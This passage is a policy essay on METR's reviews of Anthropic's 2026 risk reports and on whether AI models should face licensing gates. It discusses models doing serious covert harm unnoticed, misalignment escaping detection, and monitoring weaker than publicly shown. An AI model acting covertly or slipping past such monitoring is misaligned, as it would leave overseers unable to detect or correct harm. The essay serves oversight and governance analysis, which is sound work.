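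### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they couldn't do much serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped detection. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Other claims are that safeguards such as monitoring would probably catch most of the remaining harm.

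METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback but kept every conclusion.

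The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public one, that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

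Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted the conclusion on grounds that won't last. Models keep getting more capable, and once one could do serious covert harm, the argument would have to rest on alignment and monitoring, the parts they found weak. Readers of the public report also could not see that the missing examples were unfavourable, which is a strong practical argument for letting outsiders read the unredacted text.

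METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's February report didn't establish it. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, which had too few respondents and asked questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, treating it as evidence of low risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

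In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for automated research, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Gates exist for findings of this kind, but no outsider had the power to act on this one. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report, so readers have to check which version a model did or didn't cross.

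### Mandatory gates or flexible duties

Some people want governments to set thresholds that developers must meet, and an independent body to license each model. Others would let developers choose their own tests and limits but require them to follow what they publish.

The obvious reason for a gate is that it can be enforced. Under every arrangement described above except the EU's, an evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can only report it. A gate would also deal with conflicts of interest, because today the company that profits from a release chooses the test, invites the assessor and decides whether the result is good enough. It would also bind competitors equally, so a careful developer wouldn't lose its lead by stopping.

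The main objection to licensing is that nobody can yet measure the most serious risks well enough to base a license on them. Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verifying safety puts "the cart before the horse", since it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control even a few months ahead. METR's November assessment supports this: despite extensive access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. A licensing office would have had the same evidence and probably less expertise.

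Thresholds written into law can also become outdated. Within about six months in 2026, Anthropic changed its thresholds both for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A threshold that Congress had fixed in February could have been out of date by August, and legislatures rarely amend laws that fast. A sceptic could reply that a company may call a threshold obsolete because its model is about to cross it. Without an outside body to approve the change, nobody can tell whether the threshold is obsolete or just inconvenient for the company.

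Much of the dispute is about whether developers must prove that a model is safe or regulators must prove that it is dangerous. In its October review, METR found that the risk was probably low but the evidence was inadequate. If developers had to prove safety before release, a licensing body that accepted the review would have blocked models that METR thought were probably safe. If the regulator had to prove danger, those models would have been released, and the next, more dangerous ones might be too, on equally thin evidence. For catastrophic harm, requiring developers to prove safety seems better, but it would be expensive if the evidence stayed this weak for years, and a regulator that blocked everything would soon lose political support.

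US politics has been moving towards the second rule. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and it leaked. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's complaint that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz himself considers the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the episode better, but argued that its record of costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighs the criticisms.

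The objections about measurement and ageing are much stronger against writing a number into a statute than against giving someone outside the company a veto. A law could require each developer to propose its tests and thresholds before training ends, and a regulator to approve them, much as the FDA approves a device maker's acceptance criteria in advance. The developer could ask to change a threshold at any time, but the change would need the regulator's approval and could not apply to a model whose results the developer had already seen. The regulator could also choose the outside evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no company could dismiss its own evaluator.

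Such a regulator would still have to make difficult judgements about loss of control, and it would compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. The case for a regulator is clearest for harms people can already count, such as unauthorised transactions. It could require a published limit on the rate of these transactions now, and leave the limits on rarer and less familiar dangers open until somebody knows how to measure them.
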